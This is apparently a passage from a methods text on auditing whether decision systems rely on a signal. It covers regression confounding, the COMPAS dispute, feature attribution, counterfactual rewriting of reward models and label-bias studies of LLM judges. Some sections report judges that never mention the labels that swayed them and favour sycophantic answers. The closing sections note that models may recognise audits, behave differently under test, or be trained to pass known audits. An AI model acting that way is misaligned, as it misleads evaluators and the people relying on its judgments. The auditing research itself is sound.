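A control can be free of error and still be too coarse. Suppose the analyst knows only whether each proposal's merit is above or below average. If merit and prestige follow normal distributions, a system that outputs merit alone will seem to give prestige a weight of 0.28. Within each half, the more prestigious proposals also tend to have more merit, and the regression attributes that difference to prestige. The same thing can happen whenever an analyst fits a straight line or a few steps to a curved effect.

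Collinearity, meaning strong correlation among the inputs, makes the fitted weights imprecise, though it doesn't bias them by itself. With two inputs that correlate at ρ, the standard error of each weight is larger than if they were uncorrelated by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. If the system is a fixed formula and the analyst has all its inputs, there is no noise to magnify, and the regression recovers the weights even at 0.99. It can't do so at a correlation of 1, because a system that uses merit, one that uses prestige and one that uses half of each would all produce identical outputs.

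Collinearity also makes other errors worse, such as measurement error. If merit and prestige correlate at 0.9, and half the variance in the grades used to measure merit is noise, a system that uses only merit will appear to give prestige a weight of 0.76 and grades a weight of 0.16.

The way cases enter the sample can create a correlation too. Suppose a funder receives 400 proposals, with 100 for each combination of strong or weak proposal and famous or obscure institution, so strength and fame are unrelated. A model gives strong proposals 70 points and weak ones 40, so famous and obscure institutions both average 55. The funder then drops the weak proposals from obscure institutions, and the analyst sees only the remaining shortlist. Famous institutions still average 55 there, but obscure ones average 70. If nobody recorded strength, the model seems to penalise fame by 15 points. Statisticians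 call this conditioning on a common effect, because strength and fame both affect which proposals make the shortlist. An analyst who has all 400 proposals can make the same mistake by adding "made the shortlist" to the regression as a control.

### The COMPAS dispute

Several of these problems arose in a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its owner, Northpointe, keeps the full formula secret, so outsiders have tried to infer the weights from the scores.

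In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, which modelled the odds of receiving a medium or high score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069.

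ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely on a separate score for violent crime. The 45% figure fits one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. The regression implies that his chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. If he has five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of only 26%.

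Northpointe's published formula for the violent score has no term for race. The dispute is therefore about whether scores depend on race through something other than age and criminal history, such as the COMPAS questions about work and money.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. According to Northpointe's guide, each year of age lowers the violent score by the same amount. To test this without most of the other inputs, they assumed that everything except current age and age at first arrest can only add to the score. The lowest score at any age should then belong to someone with no other risk factors, so the lowest scores across ages should show the effect of age alone. In the data, these scores form a curve rather than the straight line implied by the published formula. A year of age lowers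 the raw violent score by 0.205 until about age 22, by 0.070 from then until about 35, and by 0.026 after about 48.

On the reconstructed curve, a 25-year-old gets 1.1 more raw points for age than a 45-year-old, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the same age group. Race correlates with age in these data. If Black defendants within an age group tend to be younger, the race coefficient will include part of the effect of age, just as the prestige coefficient included part of the effect of merit when the analyst knew only which half a proposal was in.

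When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression, they also got a large race coefficient. They then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions very little. For the general score, it reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees, the most accurate method. They inferred that, given age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

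That inference is weaker than it looks, because an input can have a sizeable weight and still add little accuracy. If race were a single split into two groups, the linear model's gain in accuracy would require a gap of at least 0.22 raw points between defendants who were otherwise alike. On the reconstructed curve for the general score, a young defendant would have to be four years younger for the score to rise that much. But such a gap would not show that COMPAS uses race, because unrecorded answers could produce it.

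The general score draws on 26 questionnaire items, but the public data that Rudin and colleagues used include answers to only the four about criminal involvement, not the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Even the age curve rests on the assumption that, at most ages, someone in the data has the lowest possible risk on the missing items. If, for example, even the least risky 19-year-olds received points for having little work experience, the lowest scores would curve upwards at young ages even if the age term were linear. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

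Even critics of another analysis can easily misidentify its functional form. An earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), said that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The published version corrects this, stating that ProPublica used three age groups.

ProPublica's controls had other weaknesses. Its staff matched court records to scores by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Later reoffending is an odd control because COMPAS could not have used it. A new arrest may depend on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood, as well as on traits that COMPAS measures and ProPublica did not. Controlling for new arrests could therefore distort the race coefficient, as the shortlist distorted the effect of fame. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important problem in the datasets that ProPublica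 built to study reoffending within two years.

### The replies

Northpointe responded to the reconstruction at the invitation of the journal that published it. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote the company as saying that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. They take this as a sign that age may enter the formula non-linearly. The company's statement is probably the best evidence for their curve, since it comes from people who know the formula, but it doesn't confirm the curve.

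Northpointe also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues recounted by arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. That weakens their earlier finding that the score hardly depends on criminal history, and it shows how much a fitted weight can depend on what the analyst counts. Northpointe further objected that when Rudin and colleagues compared models with and without age, they left age at first arrest in both. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of that variable and found none.

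Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, agreed that transparency matters but argued that a simple public formula would not be enough to judge whether a tool suits its purpose, because a risk score only informs a decision that someone else makes. Of the four premises, full knowledge of the weights would settle only P1.

Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016) had already criticized ProPublica's statistics, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that its report failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression fairly narrowly, as an attempt to identify "a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score" given the other variables. Read that way, the data support a claim about correlation, for the controls that ProPublica used, but not the further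 claim that COMPAS responds to race or to a stand-in for it.

They do not refute it either. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, whose work Rudin and colleagues mention, examined all the models that approximate COMPAS well and identified those that depend most and least on race. Past scores alone can't identify which of these models is closest to the real one. ProPublica's best-known result does not depend on the regression, because it compares scores with outcomes, whatever formula produced the scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

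### Feature attribution when the model can be queried

The COMPAS researchers had only existing scores to work with. An auditor who can run the model on new inputs is in a much better position. Many auditors use this access to compute feature-attribution scores, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the average output and reveals a case's inputs one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's score is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders.

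The result depends on what the method assumes about the inputs it hasn't yet revealed. The interventional version draws them independently of the revealed inputs, while the conditional version draws them from cases with similar values for the revealed inputs. For the system that outputs merit alone, the interventional version correctly gives prestige a score of zero. In the conditional version, revealing prestige first changes the expected output by 0.6p, because prestige predicts merit, and revealing it second changes nothing. The average is 0.3p, so the conditional version credits an input that the system never uses, for much the same reason that a regression omitting merit does.

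*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions of the Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when inputs are perfectly correlated, so a reported value is ambiguous unless the version is named. *MinShap* (2026) gives a similar example for Shapley values that measure how well inputs predict an outcome. In a chain where X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and only X₃ directly affects the outcome, X₁ and X₂ add no predictive information once X₃ is known. Averaging over all six orders in which the inputs can be added still gives X₁ about 11% of the credit and X₂ about 28%.

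The interventional version still has limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether attribution scores can show how a model's output would change if one input moved a little. They proved that, for model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no test based on scores from complete and linear methods can guarantee better results than random guessing. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average. It is linear if, in a model that simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

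For a model with a single input, the SHAP score is the output for a given case minus the average output. Suppose the input is an institution's rank and the model gives a flat bonus to every institution in the top 50. An institution ranked 20th gets a positive score, although moving it to 19th or 21st would change nothing. Another model might respond steeply to rank around 20th place but give that institution a score of zero because its output equals the average. The score depends on both the model's behaviour near the case and its behaviour far away, and a flexible model can combine any local behaviour with any score.

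People do read scores in the way the theorem warns against. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Because a theorem about the worst case might not matter in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks per dataset and checked the attribution scores against what happened when they varied one input directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods could do better, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

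The result has limits that matter for proxy audits. Most attribution methods correctly identify a linear model. The proof also assumes inputs that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no input such as a famous letterhead. Where the theorem does apply, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the change of interest and running the model many times with that change.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are collinear, no importance ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every input all at once. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, and SHAP can rank income first in about half the versions and the ratio of debt to income first in the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging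 the scores over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. They also say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, but SHAP has both.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" under collinearity, which is too strong for an audit of one deployed model. As they say, SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and two models trained from different seeds may really use different inputs. The instability across seeds is a problem for claims about a training method, or about a system that its developers retrain every month, since an audit of one month's model may be out of date by the next.

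### What a fitted weight can still support

Fitted weights predict outputs well on cases like those in the sample, as they did for Hammond's clinicians. They can also describe a disparity that remains among cases with the same recorded history, which is often reason enough to investigate. Supporting P1 requires more evidence, and analysts have two ways to find out how much more.

One check is to look at what the regression leaves unexplained. If the program has no random noise, the unexplained part comes from missing inputs, errors in the data or fitting the wrong kind of curve. In the example with noisy grades, the regression explains only 61% of the variation in the output, so the analyst should suspect that prestige is standing in for something else. For COMPAS, even flexible methods left typical errors of about half a point on the raw score.

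The other is sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding, which calculates how strong a hidden input would have to be to produce the whole fitted weight. Suppose an analyst of the funder's scores finds a weight of 15 points on fame after controlling for sample size, but suspects that the model really responds to unrecorded pilot data. By the omitted-variable formula, the causal weight of pilot data, multiplied by how much more common they are among famous institutions' proposals than among others with the same sample size, must equal 15. If pilot data counted for 30 points, as much as a large sample, they would have to be 50 percentage points more common among the famous institutions' proposals. Large samples are only 40 percentage points more common. The hidden input would therefore have to be a stronger confounder than any recorded input, and unless the analyst can name a plausible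 candidate, the model probably does use fame.

A similar calculation is possible for COMPAS. If 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants gave some unrecorded answer, that answer would have to multiply the chance of a medium or high score by about 3.7 to account for the whole 45% difference. ProPublica estimates that being under 25 multiplies the chance by 2.5. No single answer seems likely to matter more than that, but the general score uses 22 items that the public data lack, and their effects could add up. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the regression is correct, so it doesn't account for coarse age groups or faulty criminal records.

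Rescoring the same questionnaire with one answer changed would be more informative than any of these estimates. Northpointe said in its reply to Rudin and colleagues that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and scoring logic, so an agency could run this test itself.

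## Testing reliance by changing one input

An auditor who can run a system can measure an input's causal weight directly by changing that input and scoring the case again. If nothing else about the case changes, no confounder, recorded or not, can explain a difference in the score. Much of the difficulty is that many inputs are hard to change on their own.

### The average treatment effect

R(1) is the output a case gets with the signal, and R(0) is the output the same case gets without it. The signal's effect on that case is R(1) − R(0), and the average of this difference over all cases is the average treatment effect (ATE). The term comes from the statistics of experiments, where the treatment might be a drug.

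Past outputs give only the difference in means, which is the average R(1) of the cases that have the signal minus the average R(0) of the cases that lack it. It therefore compares different cases. Adding and subtracting the average R(0) of the cases that have the signal shows what it contains:

difference in means = effect on the cases that have the signal + gap that would exist without the signal

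When the funder's model adds 5 points for fame, those points account for 5 of the 17 points separating the average scores. The other 12 would remain if every proposal had an obscure letterhead.

The average effect can also depend on which cases it covers. Suppose the model adds 10 points for fame, but only to studies with small samples. Ten of the 50 proposals from famous institutions have small samples, so fame raises that group's average score by 2 points. Thirty of the 50 proposals from elsewhere have small samples, so a famous institution's name would raise their average by 6 points. Across all 100 proposals, the average treatment effect (ATE) is 4 points. A funder who wants to know how much famous institutions gain at present needs the 2-point figure, called the average treatment effect on the treated. The 6-point figure, called the average treatment effect on the untreated, is the one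 for an applicant from an obscure university who wants to know how much a famous name would add.

### Rewriting a response twice

Changing a letterhead takes one edit, but an attribute such as helpfulness or tone runs through a whole text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use a language model to make the change. They designed the method for reward models, and it has five steps:

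1. Label each response in a dataset according to whether it has the attribute, such as positive sentiment.
2. Ask a language model (they used GPT-4o) to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the attribute back in the rewritten version.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
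5. Average these differences over the dataset.

The calculation leaves out the original response's score because GPT-4o also tidies what it rewrites, even when the instruction forbids other changes. Suppose the attribute adds τ to the reward and typos subtract k. If an original has both, its score minus the score of a clean rewrite without the attribute is τ − k, which mixes the two effects. The rewrites with and without the attribute are both clean, so their scores differ by τ.

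One film review in the data began with a vowel and had many misspelled words. The reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites shows no effect from starting with a vowel, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowers the score by 2 points.

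Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate of the ATE under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it may correct typos if it does so equally often when making a text positive and when making it negative. Second, these side effects must change the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If a reward model gave lower rewards for typos only in negative reviews, the double rewrite would measure the effect of sentiment on clean text, which could differ from its effect on the original text. Imperfect rewrites can therefore give an unbiased estimate, but the proof doesn't establish that the assumptions hold for any particular attribute.

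To check the method, the researchers needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, so that typos and initial vowels were correlated. As they raised the share of misspelled words, both the difference in means and the comparison of originals with single rewrites showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

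They also treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model and measured the effect of length on its score. They dropped reviews from the sample to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The difference in mean scores between long and short reviews rose with the correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

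Many researchers had reported that reward models favour long responses. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length with the double rewrite than with the difference in means. They conclude that this "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how people had measured it. NCSOFT's reward model was meant to reduce several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. It had improved less than it seemed to, according to the double-rewrite estimate, and may have started to penalise complexity.

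### Comparing models' preferences with people's

RATE estimates a causal weight but can't show whether that weight is too large, because it includes no benchmark. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added one by having people judge the same pairs of responses as the models. The study covered five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 queries, then used RATE's double rewrite to produce two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the benchmark. The judges were paid online participants for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because those questions required technical knowledge.

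The four reward models in the study preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in only 33.7%. The length result is therefore better evidence of excess weight, even though the models' preference for structure was stronger. The gap for jargon was similar to the gap for length, with 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. Three general-purpose language models, also tested as judges, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

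Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Excess weight explains only part of this. If a model favours the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs and people favour it in 34, they must disagree on at least 26 pairs. They will disagree on more if people favour the longer version in some pairs where the model doesn't. The models' rates differed from people's by 20.5 points on average, so nearly half of the disagreement is beyond the minimum this gap requires. Some of this remainder probably comes from noise in the human votes, since the three judges of a pair often disagreed with each other.

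Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature in a response with model and human choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for models and −0.12 for people, so on average models favored responses with more of a feature and people slightly favored responses with less. Ordinary confounding is less of a concern here than in past data because the researchers set the features by rewriting the responses.

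The reward models may have learned these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. A model could turn such slight imbalances into stronger preferences, though finding an imbalance in the data doesn't prove that it caused the model's preference.

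To reduce the reliance, the researchers retrained the models on counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the response annotators had rejected, and kept that response labeled as worse. The average gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

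| Feature | Change in models' preference for it (points) | 95% interval | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

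Retraining clearly brought the models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. On structure and sycophancy, it may have moved them further away, because the models had not overvalued these features. Every added example taught the models that more of the feature is worse, so the method lowers the models' weight on that feature whether or not it was too high. Each training pair also set an original response against a rewritten one, so a model could have learned to dislike rewritten text in general. That would not explain the results in the table, since both versions in each test pair are rewrites.

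The 60.1% preference for longer responses is consistent with the finding that length bias is mostly an artefact. Both studies used double rewrites, but Reber and colleagues compared the causal effect of length with the difference in means and found that the causal effect was smaller. The preference is also fairly weak, and with 100 queries the sampling error could be up to about ten points either way. It is excessive relative to the human figure of 33.7%, and Reber and colleagues had no human figure. So reward models may give length a small positive weight where people's judgments of these pairs give it a negative one.

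The two measures can also differ, because a win rate counts only how often the longer version scores higher, while an ATE also reflects by how much. If the longer version won 60 pairs by 1 point and lost 40 by 2, the win rate would be 60% and the average effect −0.2. Lengthening an answer also means adding content to it. Useful detail and padding would have different effects, so any "effect of length" is partly an effect of what the rewriter chose to add.

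### False labels on the same text

Changing who a judge is told wrote a text avoids the problem of rewriting, because the text stays the same. Researchers have used such provenance cues, or statements about a text's source, to test language models that compare or grade other texts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a source, recorded the model's choice, then swapped the labels. Both models favoured texts labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model, and ranked texts of unknown origin last. GPT-4o also judged factual answers with an "expert" label, which it favoured most. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed how often it chose the first answer by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human" and "unknown".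 The models never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a later, larger study, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The largest effect was in Qwen3-235B's judgments of stories, where swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved its choices by 74 points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. On factual questions, 76% of the same model's explanations did. As with the clinicians in Hammond's study, the judges' explanations were a poor guide to their weights.

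The benchmark weight of a label depends on the task, as it does for a famous affiliation on a manuscript. An author's education has a weight of zero when the judge can read the whole story, but expertise has a nonzero weight when the judge can't check a factual answer. Labeling one option as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points for factual answers and 16 points for stories. Some of the 30-point shift may be a reasonable response to the risk of outdated science.

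Literary style gives a clearer benchmark of zero. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of these retellings, then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version of each better matched the style. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

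| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The original labels differed in more than authorship, because one named Queneau, a celebrated writer, and the other said the text was "AI-generated". The researchers therefore repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect was about as large each time, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

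In a further experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge one another's versions and compared each model's explanations under correct and swapped labels. When both explanations covered whether the texts followed the rules of the style, the model's argument switched to favouring the other text in 30.1% of cases.

The result for people may not extend to other tasks. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), labeling a short story as human-written or AI-written had no reliable overall effect on readers' ratings of its creativity or their enjoyment. But readers thought the stories labeled as human-written had taken much longer to write.

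In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), labels naming Claude or Gemini as the author, often falsely, moved judges' preferences by up to 50 points. The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. A Claude model that prefers text labelled as Claude's could therefore be favouring itself or responding to the brand's reputation.

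Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these explanations. They asked ten recent models to pick the 20 most useful story ingredients from a list of 200, then had every model grade all the selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no text, so the judges could not recognise their own style. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average advantage for a model's own selections fell to 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, though another analysis of all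 ten that let self-preference vary by judge found no significant effect.

They then told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Scores averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. So judges that showed no clear self-preference without labels still responded to a claim about authorship. Auditors can similarly vary the description of the person asking a question, such as their political views.

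### Finding a proxy inside a program

Testing reliance by changing one input is harder when a program reconstructs the signal from other inputs. Suppose the funder deletes the institution field, and the retrained model infers whether an institution is famous from its postcode and the overheads it charges. The tester then has no institution name to edit. In 2017, Anupam Datta, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues proposed a definition, called (ε, δ)-proxy use, for identifying a step inside the program that reconstructs the signal.

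Split the program into a component that computes an intermediate value from the inputs, and a remainder that turns this value and the inputs into a decision. The component must meet two conditions:

- **Association.** The intermediate value and the signal have an association of at least ε, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other).
- **Influence.** Take a random case and replace its intermediate value with the value from another random case, leaving the rest unchanged. The decision changes with a probability of at least δ.

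The program makes (ε, δ)-proxy use of the signal if any one component meets both conditions. A program that infers fame but never uses the result fails the influence condition. The scores from the system that outputs m − 0.6p don't correlate with prestige, but its component −0.6p is perfectly associated with prestige. If the funder accepts proposals above some cut-off score, that component will also change some decisions. Applying the definition would therefore reveal a dependence that can't be found by correlating prestige with the scores.

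Suppose the funder's model scores proposals only on sample size and funds those that score at least 60, which are the ones with large samples. Of the 100 proposals, 60 have large samples. The probability that two proposals drawn at random differ in sample size is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The decision changes whenever they differ, so the influence of this component is 0.48. Datta and colleagues measure association as the information two values share, divided by the total information in both. For sample size and fame, this is about 0.07, so an auditor will flag the component as a proxy for fame if ε is set at 0.05 but not if it is set at 0.1.

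Large samples do predict which findings hold up, so flagging a program's use of sample size would not make that use a fault. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a flagged use is a fault. Their test also needs the program's code and a sample of cases for which the signal is known. The result can depend on how the program is written, because two programs with identical outputs may compute different intermediate values. A large neural network has an enormous number of possible components, so researchers usually start from one suspected representation and change it directly, much as Laubrock moved internal states between versions of a model.

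### Correspondence audits and their critics

Economists and sociologists were changing single inputs to test human decisions long before researchers could do the same with language models. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers or landlords applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of white Americans received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with names typical of Black Americans.

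Critics have asked what a name signals besides race. S. Michael Gaddis showed in 2017 that people are more likely to recognise a name as Black if it is common among the children of less educated Black mothers. The most recognisable names may therefore signal class as well as race, and in audits that use them, class could explain some of the difference in callbacks. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several names for each race that suggest different classes.

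James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that an audit equalises only what the résumé shows, while employers also care about qualities it doesn't show. Suppose the résumés place both applicants one unit below the employer's standard, and the employer believes that unseen quality has the same average in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The applicant from the first group then has about a 16% chance of meeting the standard, and the applicant from the second has about a 2% chance. If the résumés were one unit above the standard instead, the chances would be 84% and 98%, so the second group would have the advantage. The audit correctly detects that the decision depends on the name in both cases, but the size and even the direction of the effect can depend on how good the invented résumés are.

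Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a more basic objection, that race is not an attribute one can switch while leaving the rest of a person's social position unchanged. An audit can show how a name affects a decision, but in her view, calling the result racial discrimination also requires a moral and social argument.

An employer would notice receiving the same résumé under 40 names, which limits how many versions an audit can send. This limit doesn't apply to a language model that keeps no memory between requests, so Howell and colleagues could collect 402,500 responses about only ten papers. They also paired universities in the same state, such as Harvard and Bridgewater State, which helped keep the edit narrow. The less prestigious affiliation lowered the model's quality scores by about 1.0% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer. With so many responses, even tiny effects become statistically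 significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its significance.

Heckman and Siegelman's point about the level of the applications also holds here. The ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, and the simulated reviewers recommended rejection only 6.7% of the time. As Howell and colleagues say, affiliation could change more decisions among papers closer to the threshold.

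*Justice in Judgment* made a broader edit. It gave authors names typical of their university's country, so changing the university from MIT to Midlands State University could also change the author's name from a typically American one to a typically Zimbabwean one. The resulting difference combines the effects of prestige, country and apparent ethnicity. Comparing universities within one country, such as Peking University and Henan University, would come closer to isolating prestige.

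When two attributes usually go together, an auditor can look for cases where they don't. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked five language models, each acting as a professor, to choose whether a researcher from the Global North or one from the Global South should receive an article, a dataset or a CV. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the researcher from the South in 75% to 87% of cases. But the models chose researchers from rich Southern countries, such as Qatar, much less often than those from poor ones, such as Rwanda. At equal national income, their preference for the South was weak or absent, so the label "Global South" had mostly been a proxy for poverty.

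### Unrealistic inputs, opposite effects and recognised tests

An edit that changes only the intended input can still produce a case that would never occur. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled factual answers from Reddit as written in 1950, and some of those answers must have mentioned things that didn't exist then. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, and it produced a question about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". A system's response to such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones, because its training data contained nothing like them.

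The task can be unrealistic too. Before their main experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model a single, realistic email request, and every model approved every request regardless of the sender's country. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between two people. The results are therefore useful evidence of how the models would allocate something scarce, but not of how they would answer routine email. The order of the options also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first person in 95% of cases when the Northern researcher came first and in 55% when the Southern researcher did. The researchers would have badly misjudged the smaller models' preferences if they had not presented every pair in both orders.

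Averages can hide effects that run in opposite directions. The verdict shifts in Marioriyad and colleagues' six-judge study are net figures. If swapping gender labels moved 20 choices towards the text with the male label and 20 towards the text with the female label, the reported shift would be zero, even though the labels had changed 40 choices. The study's small net effects for gender and ethnicity therefore don't show that these labels had no effect on individual verdicts. In *Justice in Judgment*, when the model QwQ 32B judged accepted papers, the more prestigious affiliation won 22.7% of comparisons and the less prestigious one won 9.8%, but a single average would show only the difference.

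Opposite effects can also occur in recognisable groups. Howell and colleagues found no significant overall effect of gender on reviewers' rejections. But the penalty for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less prestigious universities than at the more prestigious ones, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In Haverals and Martin's study, one style banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. When the labels attributed that version to a human, language models chose it 35.0 points more often than under correct labels, while people chose it 20.5 points less often. The human figure is uncertain because only 64 people judged this version with labels, but its direction is opposite to the human average for all 30 styles.

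Auditors can guard against this by counting changes in each direction and reporting results separately for groups of cases. They should also run identical inputs more than once, since a system with random variation will sometimes change its answer even when the input stays the same.

All these tests assume that a system treats a test case like any other. Language models can sometimes recognise a test, especially when two candidates differ only by a conspicuous label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to choose in 3.3% of AlDahoul and colleagues' prompts, typically on the grounds that a choice based only on nationality would be discrimination. It might choose if nationality were one detail among many in a realistic request. Developers may also have trained a model on well-known audits, so it passes them but still relies on the same signal elsewhere.

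Human participants may also behave differently if they realize what is being tested. Haverals and Martin therefore showed each person only one kind of labelling and never mentioned AI to those who saw no labels. For models, auditors can take cases from real use and change details that vary naturally among them. If the test still finds no effect, but the signal has a large weight in a well-controlled model fitted to the system's ordinary outputs, the auditor should suspect either a missing confounder or a system that behaves differently when tested.

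## Choosing the outcome to compare against

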